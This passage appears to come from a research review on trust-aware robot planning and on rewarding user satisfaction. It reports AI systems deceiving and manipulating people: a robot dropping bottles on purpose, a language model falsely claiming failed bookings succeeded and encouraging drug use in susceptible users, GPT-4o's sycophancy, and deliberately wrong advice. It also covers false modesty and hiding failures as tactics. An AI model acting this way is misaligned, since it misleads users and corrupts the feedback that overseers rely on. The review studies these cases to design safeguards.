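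The planner also counted the effects of trust only until the table was empty. If the same person and robot had another table to clear the next day, the lost trust would lower their score, which the policy did not account for. The robot had few ways to influence trust because the arm could not speak. If it could have warned the person that it often drops glasses, the person might have intervened without the robot giving up any bottles. These limitations are separate from whether the people involved would accept deliberate failure.

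### Will the person adapt?

At the table, the person can only accept or reject the robot's choice. In other tasks, the two may disagree about how to do the job, and the robot has to decide whether to insist or give way. In *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017) studied a person and a robot called HERB carrying a table out of a room. The person and robot can turn the table so that the robot faces toward or away from the door. Facing the door is better because the robot's sensor can then see the way out. If the two try to turn the table in opposite directions, it doesn't move.

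The hidden variable here is the person's adaptability, α, the probability that they switch to the robot's way after a disagreement. Nikolaidis and colleagues assumed five possible values, equally likely at the start. If the person sticks to their own way, the robot multiplies the probability of each value by 1 − α and rescales the results to add up to 1:

| Adaptability α | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
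|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| After the person insists once | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| After the person insists twice | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0 |

The full model also allows for a small chance of a random action. The robot starts by turning the table the better way, which both advances the task and tests whether the person will adapt. In a simulation with a person who never adapts, the robot gives way to the person after two steps.

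In an online experiment with 69 people who had all initially chosen the worse way, Nikolaidis and colleagues compared this robot with two others. One always insisted, so everybody had to adapt to finish the task. The other learned the person's preference by swapping roles with them and then followed it. With the robot that inferred adaptability, 57 per cent of people ended up using the better way, compared with 26 per cent with the robot that learned preferences (p = 0.036). People also rated it as more trustworthy than the robot that always insisted (p = 0.048). However, they were not significantly more satisfied with it, which the researchers attribute to the short interaction through a computer interface.

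Repeating the task revealed a problem with treating adaptability as a fixed trait. In a second experiment, 43 people carried the table four times, and the robot reset its belief halfway through. People who had insisted on their own way trusted the robot more after it gave in to them, but only 13 per cent switched to its way in the second half. In a third experiment, people carried the table and then met the robot in a corridor, where each had to choose a side. Of those who had insisted on their own way when carrying the table, 79 per cent insisted again in the corridor. Some said they expected the robot to give way because it had done so before.

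By giving way, the robot may therefore have taught people to insist, just as an overly cautious self-driving car teaches drivers not to let it in. A planner that treats α as constant cannot predict this drawback, which would matter most for a robot that interacts with the same person every day.

### Who decides what is better

Carrying a table with a person forces the robot to compromise, because the table doesn't move until they agree. The robot isn't forced to compromise when the person gives commands but only the robot moves things. Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, had 51 people use a joystick to steer a robot arm towards one of two bottles. A robot optimizing only for the task would ignore the joystick and go to the better bottle every time. The researchers therefore subtracted up to 0.32 points for each step in which the robot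 appeared to be heading for a different bottle from the one the person wanted.

The better bottle was worth 11 points and the other 10, so the robot could fully disagree with the person for about three steps before the penalty for disagreement cancelled the extra point. Without that penalty, the robot would always insist on the better bottle. The designers chose these numbers, which determine how far the robot overrides the person.

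Of the 16 people who worked with the adaptive robot, 9 steered to the better bottle in their last trial and 12 did so at least once in three trials. With a robot that only assisted them, 15 of 17 kept to their original choice throughout. People trusted the adaptive robot more than one that always went to the better bottle (p = 0.010). Trust did not differ significantly between the adaptive and assisting robots.

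However, the researchers defined the "better" bottle as the one each person had not picked, to imitate a case in which the robot knows something the person doesn't, such as that one bottle is too heavy. The results show that a robot can change people's choices without losing much trust, but switching bottles only raised the score in the researchers' formula and didn't benefit the participants. If the robot were wrong about which bottle was better, the same policy would lead cooperative people to the worse one.

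A robot that can speak may not have to rely on pushing. In *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2017) returned to the table-carrying task and let the robot say "Let's rotate the table clockwise." Someone who resists a push may still agree to a request, so they added a second hidden variable, compliance, for how likely the person is to follow a spoken command. All participants switched to the robot's way when it could give commands, compared with 60 per cent when it could only push, and trust was similar in both groups. Saying "I think I know the best way of doing the task" did not help in the same way, because many people doubted it.

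*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) models a person who gradually learns what the robot can do. The robot decides whether to demonstrate an ability or to take the best action given what the person already knows. In an experiment with people, teams did better with this robot than with robots that assumed the person would adapt completely.

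### Deciding when to ask for help

A robot can also avoid an unwanted intervention by asking the person for help. In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024), people supervised the simulated grocery-shelf robot without the ball-tracking task. For each item, the robot either tries by itself or asks the person to steer the arm with a joystick. If it tries, the person can interrupt. The team earns 3 points for a success, 1 when the robot asks for help and nothing when the person interrupts, and loses 4 points for a failure. The robot succeeds 97 per cent of the time when the path to the item is clear and 75 per cent when there is an obstacle.

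The researchers learned a model with two levels of trust from the behaviour of 33 people. For items behind an obstacle, it gives these figures:

| | High trust | Low trust |
|---|---|---|
| Person lets the robot try | 94% | 43% |
| Expected points if the robot tries | 1.18 | 0.54 |
| Points if the robot asks for help | 1 | 1 |

Under the computed policy, the robot never asks for help when the path is clear. When there is an obstacle, it asks unless the probability that the person's trust is high exceeds about 0.73. Asking may also repair trust, since in the model a request for help with a difficult item has a 13 per cent chance of turning low trust into high. But the standard error of that estimate is 17 percentage points, so the true effect could be zero.

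Planning ahead had little effect on the robot's actions under this policy. If the robot considered only the current item, trying would be worth 0.54 + 0.64q points, where q is the probability of high trust, and asking would be worth 1 point. The two are equal when q is about 0.73, which is the threshold that the full calculation produced.

Mangalindan and colleagues tested the policy with 18 new people. Each person worked with a trust-aware robot that followed the policy for 40 items and with a robot that ignored trust for another 40. The median score was 84 with the trust-aware robot and 69 with the other (p = 0.0007). Scores on a trust questionnaire averaged 44 before the experiment, 50.7 after working with the trust-aware robot and 44.9 after working with the other.

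The comparison robot never asked for help, although it calculated nearly the same expected score for asking (1 point) as for trying a difficult item (1.02 points). A robot that always asked for help with difficult items would score about 76 points on average (20 easy items at 2.79 points each and 20 difficult ones at 1 point). This simple rule might have achieved nearly half of the improvement without any estimate of trust. Luck probably contributed too, because with these success rates even a robot that nobody ever interrupted would average only about 81 points, less than the trust-aware robot's median.

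### Trust as a requirement

In the designs so far, trust influences the robot's choices only through its effect on the score. *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (Yu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) made trust part of the task. A self-driving car had to pass three intersections in a given order without the driver's trust ever falling to the lowest of seven levels. On arrival, the car's belief had to give a probability of at least 0.5 that trust was at one of the top two levels.

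The car's choice of route affected trust because different roads led past a pedestrian, an obstacle or an oncoming truck. The planner maximized the probability of meeting all the requirements. It calculated lower and upper bounds on this probability and narrowed the gap between them to 0.01. It predicted success rates of 84 and 73 per cent for two sets of intersections.

Twenty-one people then rode both journeys in a driving simulator. Eighteen of the first set of journeys and 17 of the second met the requirements. The car that planned for trust met them in 85 per cent of journeys overall, compared with 77.5 per cent for a car that took the shortest route. The difference is about three journeys in forty, so the experiment is stronger evidence for the model's predictions than for the advantage of planning for trust. Yu and colleagues also noticed that repeatedly seeing the car handle the same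 kind of incident did not always raise trust, and that trust was hard to restore once it had been low for a long time.

A rule that trust must never fall below a certain level prevents the planner from sacrificing trust to earn more points. The deliberately failing robot would break this rule. But the rule doesn't prevent overtrust. Preventing that would require an upper limit that depends on what the robot can do.

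### Adjusting speed and distance to stress

Other robots respond to the person's current state without planning far ahead. The industrial arm in *PRO-MIND* (Lagomarsino, Lorenzini and colleagues, 2024) changes its path, speed and smoothness while it works beside someone.

The robot uses a camera to estimate whether the person is paying attention to it and how much mental effort they are making. If the person is distracted or their mental effort rises, the robot enlarges two safety zones around them. The arm bends its path to stay out of the zone for perceived safety, and stops if it enters the zone for physical safety. The path is a B-spline, a smooth curve shaped by a series of control points. Moving one point changes only the nearby part of the curve, so the arm can move around the person without a jolt.

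A separate part of the system sets the timing. It estimates stress from variations in the person's heartbeat and from frantic movements. Slow, smooth robot motion is easier on the person but reduces output, so the system calculates several compromises between duration and smoothness and chooses one to suit the person's current stress. An earlier version adjusted only the speed, and it was slow to detect stress because it relied only on the heartbeat. Lagomarsino and colleagues tested the newer system with several people in two manual tasks, and report that it limited workload and stress while improving the team's productivity.

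Unlike a POMDP planner, a reactive controller does not predict how an action will affect the person's state many steps later, and for comfort it may not need to. If an arm passes too close to someone's face, a wider path helps at once, and if the robot has misjudged the person, it can correct the mistake on the next movement. A reactive controller is usually enough when cues closely reflect the person's state, the robot's adjustments take effect quickly, and mistakes are easy to undo.

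The wine glass task doesn't meet these conditions. The robot gets only one chance at the glass, and it must build trust several steps earlier, when the immediate reward favours a different action. But even for a problem of this kind, a fixed rule may be enough, such as taking the safe objects first. In the test of prosociality, a robot that always helped scored as well as one that planned over beliefs. Before building a planner, designers could use the learned model to check in simulation whether a fixed rule does equally well.

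A reactive controller can also increase a person's stress when its action worsens the cause. Suppose a worker is stressed because an order is late. The robot detects the stress and slows down, which delays the order further and makes the worker more stressed. A planner whose transition model included the deadline could predict this and speed the robot up instead.

### How computing cost grows

Each new hidden variable multiplies the number of states, and the number of possible beliefs grows much faster. If a planner rounded every probability to the nearest tenth, it would have to consider 8,008 beliefs about seven levels of trust, and about 52 billion if it also tracked seven levels of comfort. Solvers such as SARSOP therefore examine only the beliefs that the robot is likely to reach.

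The robots tested with people have therefore used small models. The joystick task had 520 states and the table-carrying task had 3,670. According to Nikolaidis and colleagues, SARSOP can handle hundreds of thousands of states when the model separates visible variables from hidden ones. In the table-carrying task, tracking all five components of the person's internal state at seven levels each would reach or exceed that limit.

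A longer memory also requires more computation. In the table-carrying model, people react to the last few steps, so the state must include both partners' actions in each one. Each partner can turn the table in two ways, so every remembered step multiplies the number of states by four. When Nikolaidis and colleagues tried a memory of one step in a pilot study with 30 people, the person and the robot sometimes kept switching sides, like two pedestrians trying to pass each other. The robot then mistook people who were returning to their own preference for people who were adapting, which happened in 23 per cent of cases. A memory of three steps corrected this but required sixteen times as many states.

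Yusuf, Nasir and Khan (2026), in *Stochastic Decision-Making Framework for Human-Robot Collaboration in Industrial Applications*, propose a model with two hidden variables, motivation and aggression, each with three levels. These multiply the number of states by only nine. The visible variables, such as the priority and remaining duration of each job, account for the rest. If every priority and duration has four levels, the variables they define have about 2.4 million combinations. (Their own formula gives 26,244, but it leaves out two variables and one level of each priority and duration.)

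To avoid solving such a large POMDP, Yusuf and colleagues first compute the best action for each state as if the robot could see everything. During the work, the robot scores each action by adding up the probabilities it assigns to the states where that action is best, then takes the action with the highest score. This requires far less computation, but they tested it only in simulation. It also has a serious weakness: the robot never chooses an action whose only purpose is to gather information, because a robot that could see everything would not need to. In the Tiger problem, an agent using this method never listens and opens a door at random, for an average of −45 points.

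A less drastic way to save computing time is to plan only a few steps ahead. Mangalindan and colleagues suggest describing trust with simple equations and using model predictive control, in which the robot plans a limited number of steps, carries out the first and then plans again. The planning horizon has to be long enough to include the reward. At the table, a robot that planned only three objects ahead could start with the glass, because its plan would not include the benefit of five successes in the right order.

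## Making satisfaction the robot's goal

The table-clearing robot estimates trust because trust affects the score. Tsoi and colleagues propose including the person's satisfaction in the reward, so that the robot pursues it directly. This change is delicate because the robot can influence the person's satisfaction but can only estimate it.

### Means, limit or goal

A robot can treat a person's internal state as a means, a limit or a goal. Chen and colleagues' robot builds trust as a means of getting the person to let it take the glass, and it can stop building trust when it doesn't need the person's cooperation. The self-driving car that Yu and colleagues tested treated trust as a limit, and could take any route that kept the driver's trust above the lowest level.

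For Tsoi and colleagues, the internal state is part of the goal. Their reward has two components:

R(e, p, a) = ⟨r_task(e, a), r_sat(e, p, a)⟩

The term r_task rewards progress on the task, regardless of what the person thinks of it, and r_sat rewards the person's satisfaction. The robot in Zahedi and colleagues' token game also had this kind of goal, because its reward rose with the person's prosociality.

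When a person already lets a robot do everything, the robot gains nothing by raising trust further if it treats trust as a means, but it still gains by pleasing the person more if satisfaction is its goal.

Two separate rewards do not tell the robot which plan is best, because one plan may get more work done and another may please the person more. Tsoi and colleagues leave the balance to the designer. The simplest method is to choose a weight, w, and maximise r_task + w·r_sat. Suppose that a robot brings parts to someone at a workbench and can work in three ways:

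| How the robot works | Parts per hour | Satisfaction (0 to 10) | Total if w = 0.2 | Total if w = 1 | Total if w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and close to the person | 10 | 3 | **10.6** | 13 | 19 |
| More slowly, on a wider path | 8 | 7 | 9.4 | **15** | 29 |
| With frequent stops to chat | 3 | 9 | 4.8 | 12 | **30** |

The robot rushes when the weight w is below 0.5, takes the wider path when it is between 0.5 and 2.5, and spends much of its time chatting when it is above 2.5. At w = 1, the robot will give up one part per hour for one more point of satisfaction. The effect of a given weight depends on the satisfaction scale. If the designer switched to a 100-point questionnaire and left w at 1, satisfaction would count ten times as much and the robot would start chatting.

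If the robot instead treated satisfaction as a limit, keeping it at 6 or above and otherwise delivering as many parts as possible, it would take the wider path and gain nothing from pleasing the person further. When satisfaction is the goal, the robot can always gain by raising it, so it always has an incentive to exploit errors in its estimate.

### Cues without satisfaction

The robot never observes r_sat, so it has to average r_sat over its belief about the person. That belief depends on cues such as smiles, so the robot could raise its estimate by eliciting those cues.

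If a robot's model is correct, it cannot expect to raise its estimate of a person's satisfaction by changing only the cue it observes. Before the cue arrives, its estimate already equals the average of the estimates it might hold afterwards, weighted by their probability. But if its observation model ignores how its own action affects the cue, such an action can raise the estimate without making the person more satisfied.

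In an invented example, a person is equally likely to be satisfied or dissatisfied. During ordinary work, satisfied people smile 60 per cent of the time and dissatisfied people 20 per cent. When the robot makes a cheerful remark, 90 per cent of satisfied people and 80 per cent of dissatisfied people smile, out of politeness, but the remark changes nobody's satisfaction.

| Robot's observation model | P(satisfied) after a smile | P(satisfied) after no smile | Average after a cheerful remark |
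|---|---|---|---|
| Allows for the remark | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Learned from ordinary work only | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.69 |

A robot with the second model would keep making cheerful remarks. Predictors of people's impressions are often wrong even when no robot is trying to exploit them, so a planner that searches for high estimates is likely to find errors like this one.

The wording of a goal can also lead to the mistake. Zahedi and colleagues define "prosocial shaping" as choosing actions that "shape the robot's belief about the human's latent prosocial state". Read literally, this definition counts the robot as successful when its estimate of that state rises, even if the person has not changed.

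The clearest evidence from real users comes from a chatbot. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained versions of Meta's assistant partly on whether users would react to a reply with a heart, which they do for about one message in a thousand. The rest of the reward came from separate predictors of helpfulness and safety. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from the public:

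| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a friendly conversation, so messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as others to receive one. The version with the highest weight started saying goodbye to people who hadn't finished. Both versions trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

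The predictor of hearts had seemed reliable before this training. Its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts users gave across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, which developers had not trained for hearts. It also correctly predicted that hearts would increase after the training. But hearts did not reliably track satisfaction, and this problem cannot be found by testing how well the predictor predicts hearts.

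### Lowered expectations

A robot can also raise satisfaction without doing better work. In the earlier example, a person who expected 0.6 and got results of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 ended at −0.05, almost neutral. If the same person starts with an expectation of 0.3, the same results give a very different total:

| Task | Expected | Got | Change in satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.40 | +0.10 |
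| 2 | 0.35 | 0.60 | +0.25 |
| 3 | 0.475 | 0.80 | +0.325 |
| Total | | | +0.675 |

The robot gains 0.725 if it can persuade the person beforehand that it is half as good as it is.

How the robot lowers the person's expectation matters. In this model, the expectation moves halfway towards each result, so a run of better-than-expected results raises satisfaction by twice as much as it raises the expectation. If the robot failed on purpose to lower the expectation from 0.6 to 0.3, satisfaction would fall by 1.2, because shortfalls count double. Raising the expectation back to 0.6 through good work would restore only 0.6 of that satisfaction. But if the robot lowers the expectation by saying "I'm not very good at this", satisfaction doesn't fall. In this model, false modesty is therefore better than bad work, especially with newcomers, who have no experience to compare the claim with.

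A person who expects little may do more of the work by hand, which lowers r_task and could reduce the gain. If satisfaction also started 0.3 lower, as Oliver's theory would allow, the robot's advantage would shrink from 0.725 to 0.425.

Tsoi and colleagues suggest that a robot might sometimes aim to exceed low expectations to create a pleasant surprise. Surprising a person whose expectations are already low is fine, but the same reward gives the robot a reason to lower them first. The reward can also favor honesty. A person who starts by expecting 0.9 would end at −0.925 after the same three results, so telling them the true average of 0.6 would gain 0.875. To distinguish this warning from false modesty, a designer would have to look beyond the satisfaction reward and compare what the robot says about its ability with its record.

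### Undeserved trust

If r_sat rewards high trust, one option Tsoi and colleagues mention, the robot gains by hiding its failures. Chen and colleagues computed a trust-maximising policy that did something similar by reaching for the glass first. A planner that used the estimates from the hospital delivery experiment to keep trust high would learn to deny every mistake.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model that learned to lie in this way. A simulated user asked it to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give poor feedback when they heard about the error. After training on this feedback, the model claimed the booking had succeeded or tried to talk users out of the trip. A robot that tightens bolts where the worker can't see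 them would have the same opportunity to hide a failure.

In another setting, 2 per cent of the simulated users gave positive feedback when the model encouraged harmful behaviour such as drug use. The model learned to recognise these users from their background, encouraged only them, and gave everyone else proper advice. An average satisfaction score would not reveal this. The researchers wrote the feedback so that a model could exploit it, so the experiment shows that a model can learn such tactics in training, but not how many real people would reward them.

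Real users sometimes approve of worse behaviour. In April 2025, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward for an update of GPT-4o, and the new model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adding the ratings and making other changes probably weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Users in a small trial had liked the update, while some expert testers had thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and began withdrawing it four days later.

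More recently, Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave about 400 people one of four versions of an assistant, either to discuss policy questions or to get advice on their emails. In a separate test, they measured how accurate each version stayed when a user kept pressing for a wrong answer:

| Version | Accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy before agreement | 81.9% |
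| No special instructions | 59.6% |
| Told to agree and validate as much as possible | 8.7% |

People rated the most accurate version as less satisfying and less respectful than any of the others. But the extra flattery in the most agreeable version did not raise ratings significantly above those for the version with no instructions. The quality of the finished emails did not differ significantly either. A robot trained on these ratings would learn to avoid contradicting people, which would make it somewhat less reliable.

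In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), five hundred people tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6 per cent most wanted to keep talking to the flattering one. These participants tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were not significantly more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

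*Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of real conversations with Anthropic's Claude, found above-average approval ratings for conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. Some people sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then immediately regretted it. If a person rates the conversation before sending the message, the rating cannot reflect that regret.

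A robot has less room to mislead people than a chatbot does, because a person at the table can see whether the can is on the tray or on the floor. It has more room when the result is hidden, as with the torque on a bolt, or when the person has no way to judge it.

### Is it safer to model the influence?

Tsoi and colleagues recognise the danger and call it "influential inseparability". A robot that can reassure a worried person by moving smoothly can use the same skill to reassure someone who ought to be worried. Harmful influence has no separate mechanism that a designer could remove.

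They conclude that the robot should explicitly model its influence on people. Robots affect people's trust and expectations whether or not their designers plan for it, and a robot that earns reward through people's reactions may come to manipulate them. Designers can predict how each action will change trust, and forbid some of those changes, only if trust is a variable in the model.

An obvious reply is that the model also gives the planner a way to influence people deliberately. Only the planner with a model of trust found the tactic of dropping a bottle on purpose. The comparison robot at the table, which had no such model, influenced people by accident when it reached for the glass, but it never dropped a bottle on purpose because it had no way to work out that this would help.

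Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, found a similar result in simulation. A robot scans 15 sites for threats and advises a person whether to wear protective gear at each one. In one model, a person who distrusts the robot ignores its advice and uses their own judgement, and in the other they do the opposite of what it says. When the robot assumed the second model, its best plan was to give a distrustful person the wrong advice so that they would do the right thing. The wrong advice would also lower their trust further, making them more likely to do the opposite next time.

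Guo and colleagues corrected this by adding a bonus whenever the advice matched the actual presence or absence of a threat. The bonus started at about 30 points and shrank almost to nothing by the last site. These are the average scores for an accurate robot that assumed contrary behaviour and met a person with an initial trust of 0.33:

| Reward | What a distrustful person really does | Mission score | Final trust |
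|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | The opposite | −768 | 0.22 |
| Task only | Uses own judgement | −809 | 0.22 |
| Task plus bonus | The opposite | −833 | 0.35 |
| Task plus bonus | Uses own judgement | −763 | 0.35 |

If people really were contrary, the bonus lowered the score by 65 points. If they weren't, it raised it by 46, because without the bonus the robot had misled people who would have done better with honest advice. A robot that correctly assumed independent judgement scored −711 without any bonus and ended with a trust of 0.48. The robot's manipulation therefore came from assuming that people were contrary, and it did harm when that assumption was false. Guo and colleagues call the bonus "trust-seeking", but in practice it rewards correct advice. The robot can check its advice against what the person finds at the site, so the bonus is much harder to game than an estimate of trust.

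The reply therefore applies more strongly to robots that work for a fixed task score, where adding a model of trust can introduce manipulation, than to systems that learn from people's reactions. The language model that lied about bookings had no explicit variable for the user's trust and found the tactic by trial and error. A robot that learns from smiles or ratings can likewise still learn to manipulate people without a model of trust, and leaving the model out makes the manipulation harder to detect.

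Modelling the influence still does not settle which influence is acceptable. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies systems that can change the standards by which people judge them. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each later one at +100. The total after three exposures is +100, so a system that maximises the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. The satisfaction reward that Tsoi and colleagues propose also scores each moment by the person's state at that moment.

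Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found a weakness in each. For example:

- Judging everything by the person's initial preferences can lock them in. It can also make someone miserable, as when a system pushes a man to fulfil his ambition to be a poet and he turns out to hate the life.
- Allowing only the changes that would have happened if the system had done nothing rules out most useful actions. In most of their examples, the system could then do nothing at all.
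- Requiring that every version of the person prefer the system's behaviour to inaction permits some good influence, but again often leaves only inaction.

Inaction is an awkward standard for judging a robot's effect on people's trust, because a robot that stands still beside someone may lose their trust. A robot that does its job well will usually gain trust, so a strict ban on changing people's trust would forbid it from succeeding in front of them.

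Optimizing for satisfaction over a longer period is only a partial remedy. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Carroll and colleagues agree that a longer horizon can reveal delayed negative effects, such as the disappointment that follows clickbait. But it also makes slower kinds of manipulation possible and gives them more time to succeed.

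A further problem is that the robot has to enforce any rule about the person's state using an estimate. Suppose a rule requires the probability of satisfaction to stay above 0.6. The cheerful robot described above would estimate 0.69 and treat the rule as met, when the true probability was 0.50. If the reward and the rule depend on the same estimate, an error that inflates the reward also weakens the rule. Checks should therefore use separate evidence, such as answers to questions asked by someone other than the robot, and this evidence should never enter the robot's reward. This only partly supports the conclusion of Tsoi and colleagues, because an explicit model makes rules possible but designers should not rely on that model alone to enforce them.

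### Safeguards

Researchers have tested very few protections with people:

| Safeguard | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Keep trust above a minimum | 21 people in a driving simulator |
| Aim for calibrated trust | Chen and colleagues tested raising trust with people and lowering it in simulation |
| Reward accurate advice as well as the task | Guo and colleagues tested it in simulation |
| Add safety training or filter out bad conversations | Williams and colleagues tested both with simulated users, and both helped only partly |
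| Count approval only when a reply is also helpful | Han and colleagues proposed it |
| Limit how fast trust may change, and penalise loss of autonomy | Tsoi and colleagues proposed both |
| Disclosure, consent, opt-out and audit logs | None of these studies tested them as protection against manipulation |

Calibrated trust is a better target than high trust because it gives the robot no reason to seek more trust than its performance justifies. A designer could penalise the gap between the person's trust and the robot's success rate, but the robot might still close that gap dishonestly. In Guo and Yang's illustration, trust in a robot that succeeds nine times out of ten settles at only 0.78, and the robot would have to hide more than half of its failures to raise it to 0.90. Designers would also need to prohibit false signals, whether these raise or lower trust.

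A limit on how quickly a robot can change a person's trust would stop it from winning someone over in a few minutes, but not from gaining unearned trust slowly over a year. The limit could also do harm if it applied to decreases, because a person should lose trust quickly when a brake fails. A sensible limit would restrict only increases that the robot's results do not justify, and would allow honest warnings. Enforcing it would still be difficult, because a limit of 0.05 per task, on a scale from 0 to 1, would be smaller than the typical error of Guo and Yang's trust model.

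When Williams and colleagues used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot sometimes learned subtler manipulation. Mixing in safety training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved scores on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence.

Disclosure would mean telling people that the robot estimates their trust or satisfaction, which cues it uses, and what it does with the estimate. Consent would let them accept some uses and refuse others. A worker might let the robot slow down when they seem tense but not let it plan how to change their opinion of it. If they opted out, the robot could treat their internal state as fixed and set w to zero. These choices mean less where people can't freely refuse. An employee may worry about what a manager will think, and a visitor who meets a robot in a hospital corridor has no chance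 to consent.

An explicit model would be useful for audit logs. For each decision, the robot could record its belief, the options it considered and the change it predicted in the person. An engineer could then rerun the decision with the person's state held constant. If the robot chose a different action, it had probably chosen the original one for its influence on the person. This check would flag a robot that drops bottles on purpose, but also one that takes the bottles first to earn trust, so someone would still have to judge each case.

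One way to judge an action is to ask whether it would still work if the person knew the reason for it. Someone who knows that the robot is lifting bottles first to earn their trust can still take the lifting as evidence of what the robot can do. False modesty and hiding failures would not work if the person knew the reason for them.

### Failing on purpose

Deliberate failure also stops working once the person knows about it. If they knew that the robot was dropping bottles on purpose to stop them trusting it with the glass, they would learn nothing about its grip from the drops.

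The robot deliberately makes the person believe that it tried to hold the bottle and couldn't, which is deception in the ordinary sense, even when the motive is good. The false belief does give the person a more accurate view of the risk to the glass, and the team avoids a large loss. But the plan depends on misplaced trust, because the model assumes that people do not expect the robot to deceive them. Anyone who found out would have reason to doubt the robot's intentions as well as its skill, and might dismiss its real failures as tricks.

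Chen and colleagues justify the tactic on the grounds that the arm cannot speak, but that justification no longer applies once a robot can say "I drop wine glasses nine times out of ten". The warning is true and is only about the glass, so the person can keep trusting the robot with bottles.

The problem is harder when a person hears the warning and ignores it. People in the table-carrying study often doubted a robot that said it knew the best way to do the task, so words alone may not always be enough. Chen and colleagues did not compare a warning with a staged failure. The robot could still demonstrate the problem openly by announcing that it will show how its grip slips and then trying to lift a plastic cup.

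Designers could give even a silent robot alternatives, such as a warning light on its arm, a notice on the table, or the option to leave an object for the person. The table-clearing robot could not leave the glass. If it could have, doing so would have scored the same as an intervention, and the robot would have had no reason to lower anyone's trust.
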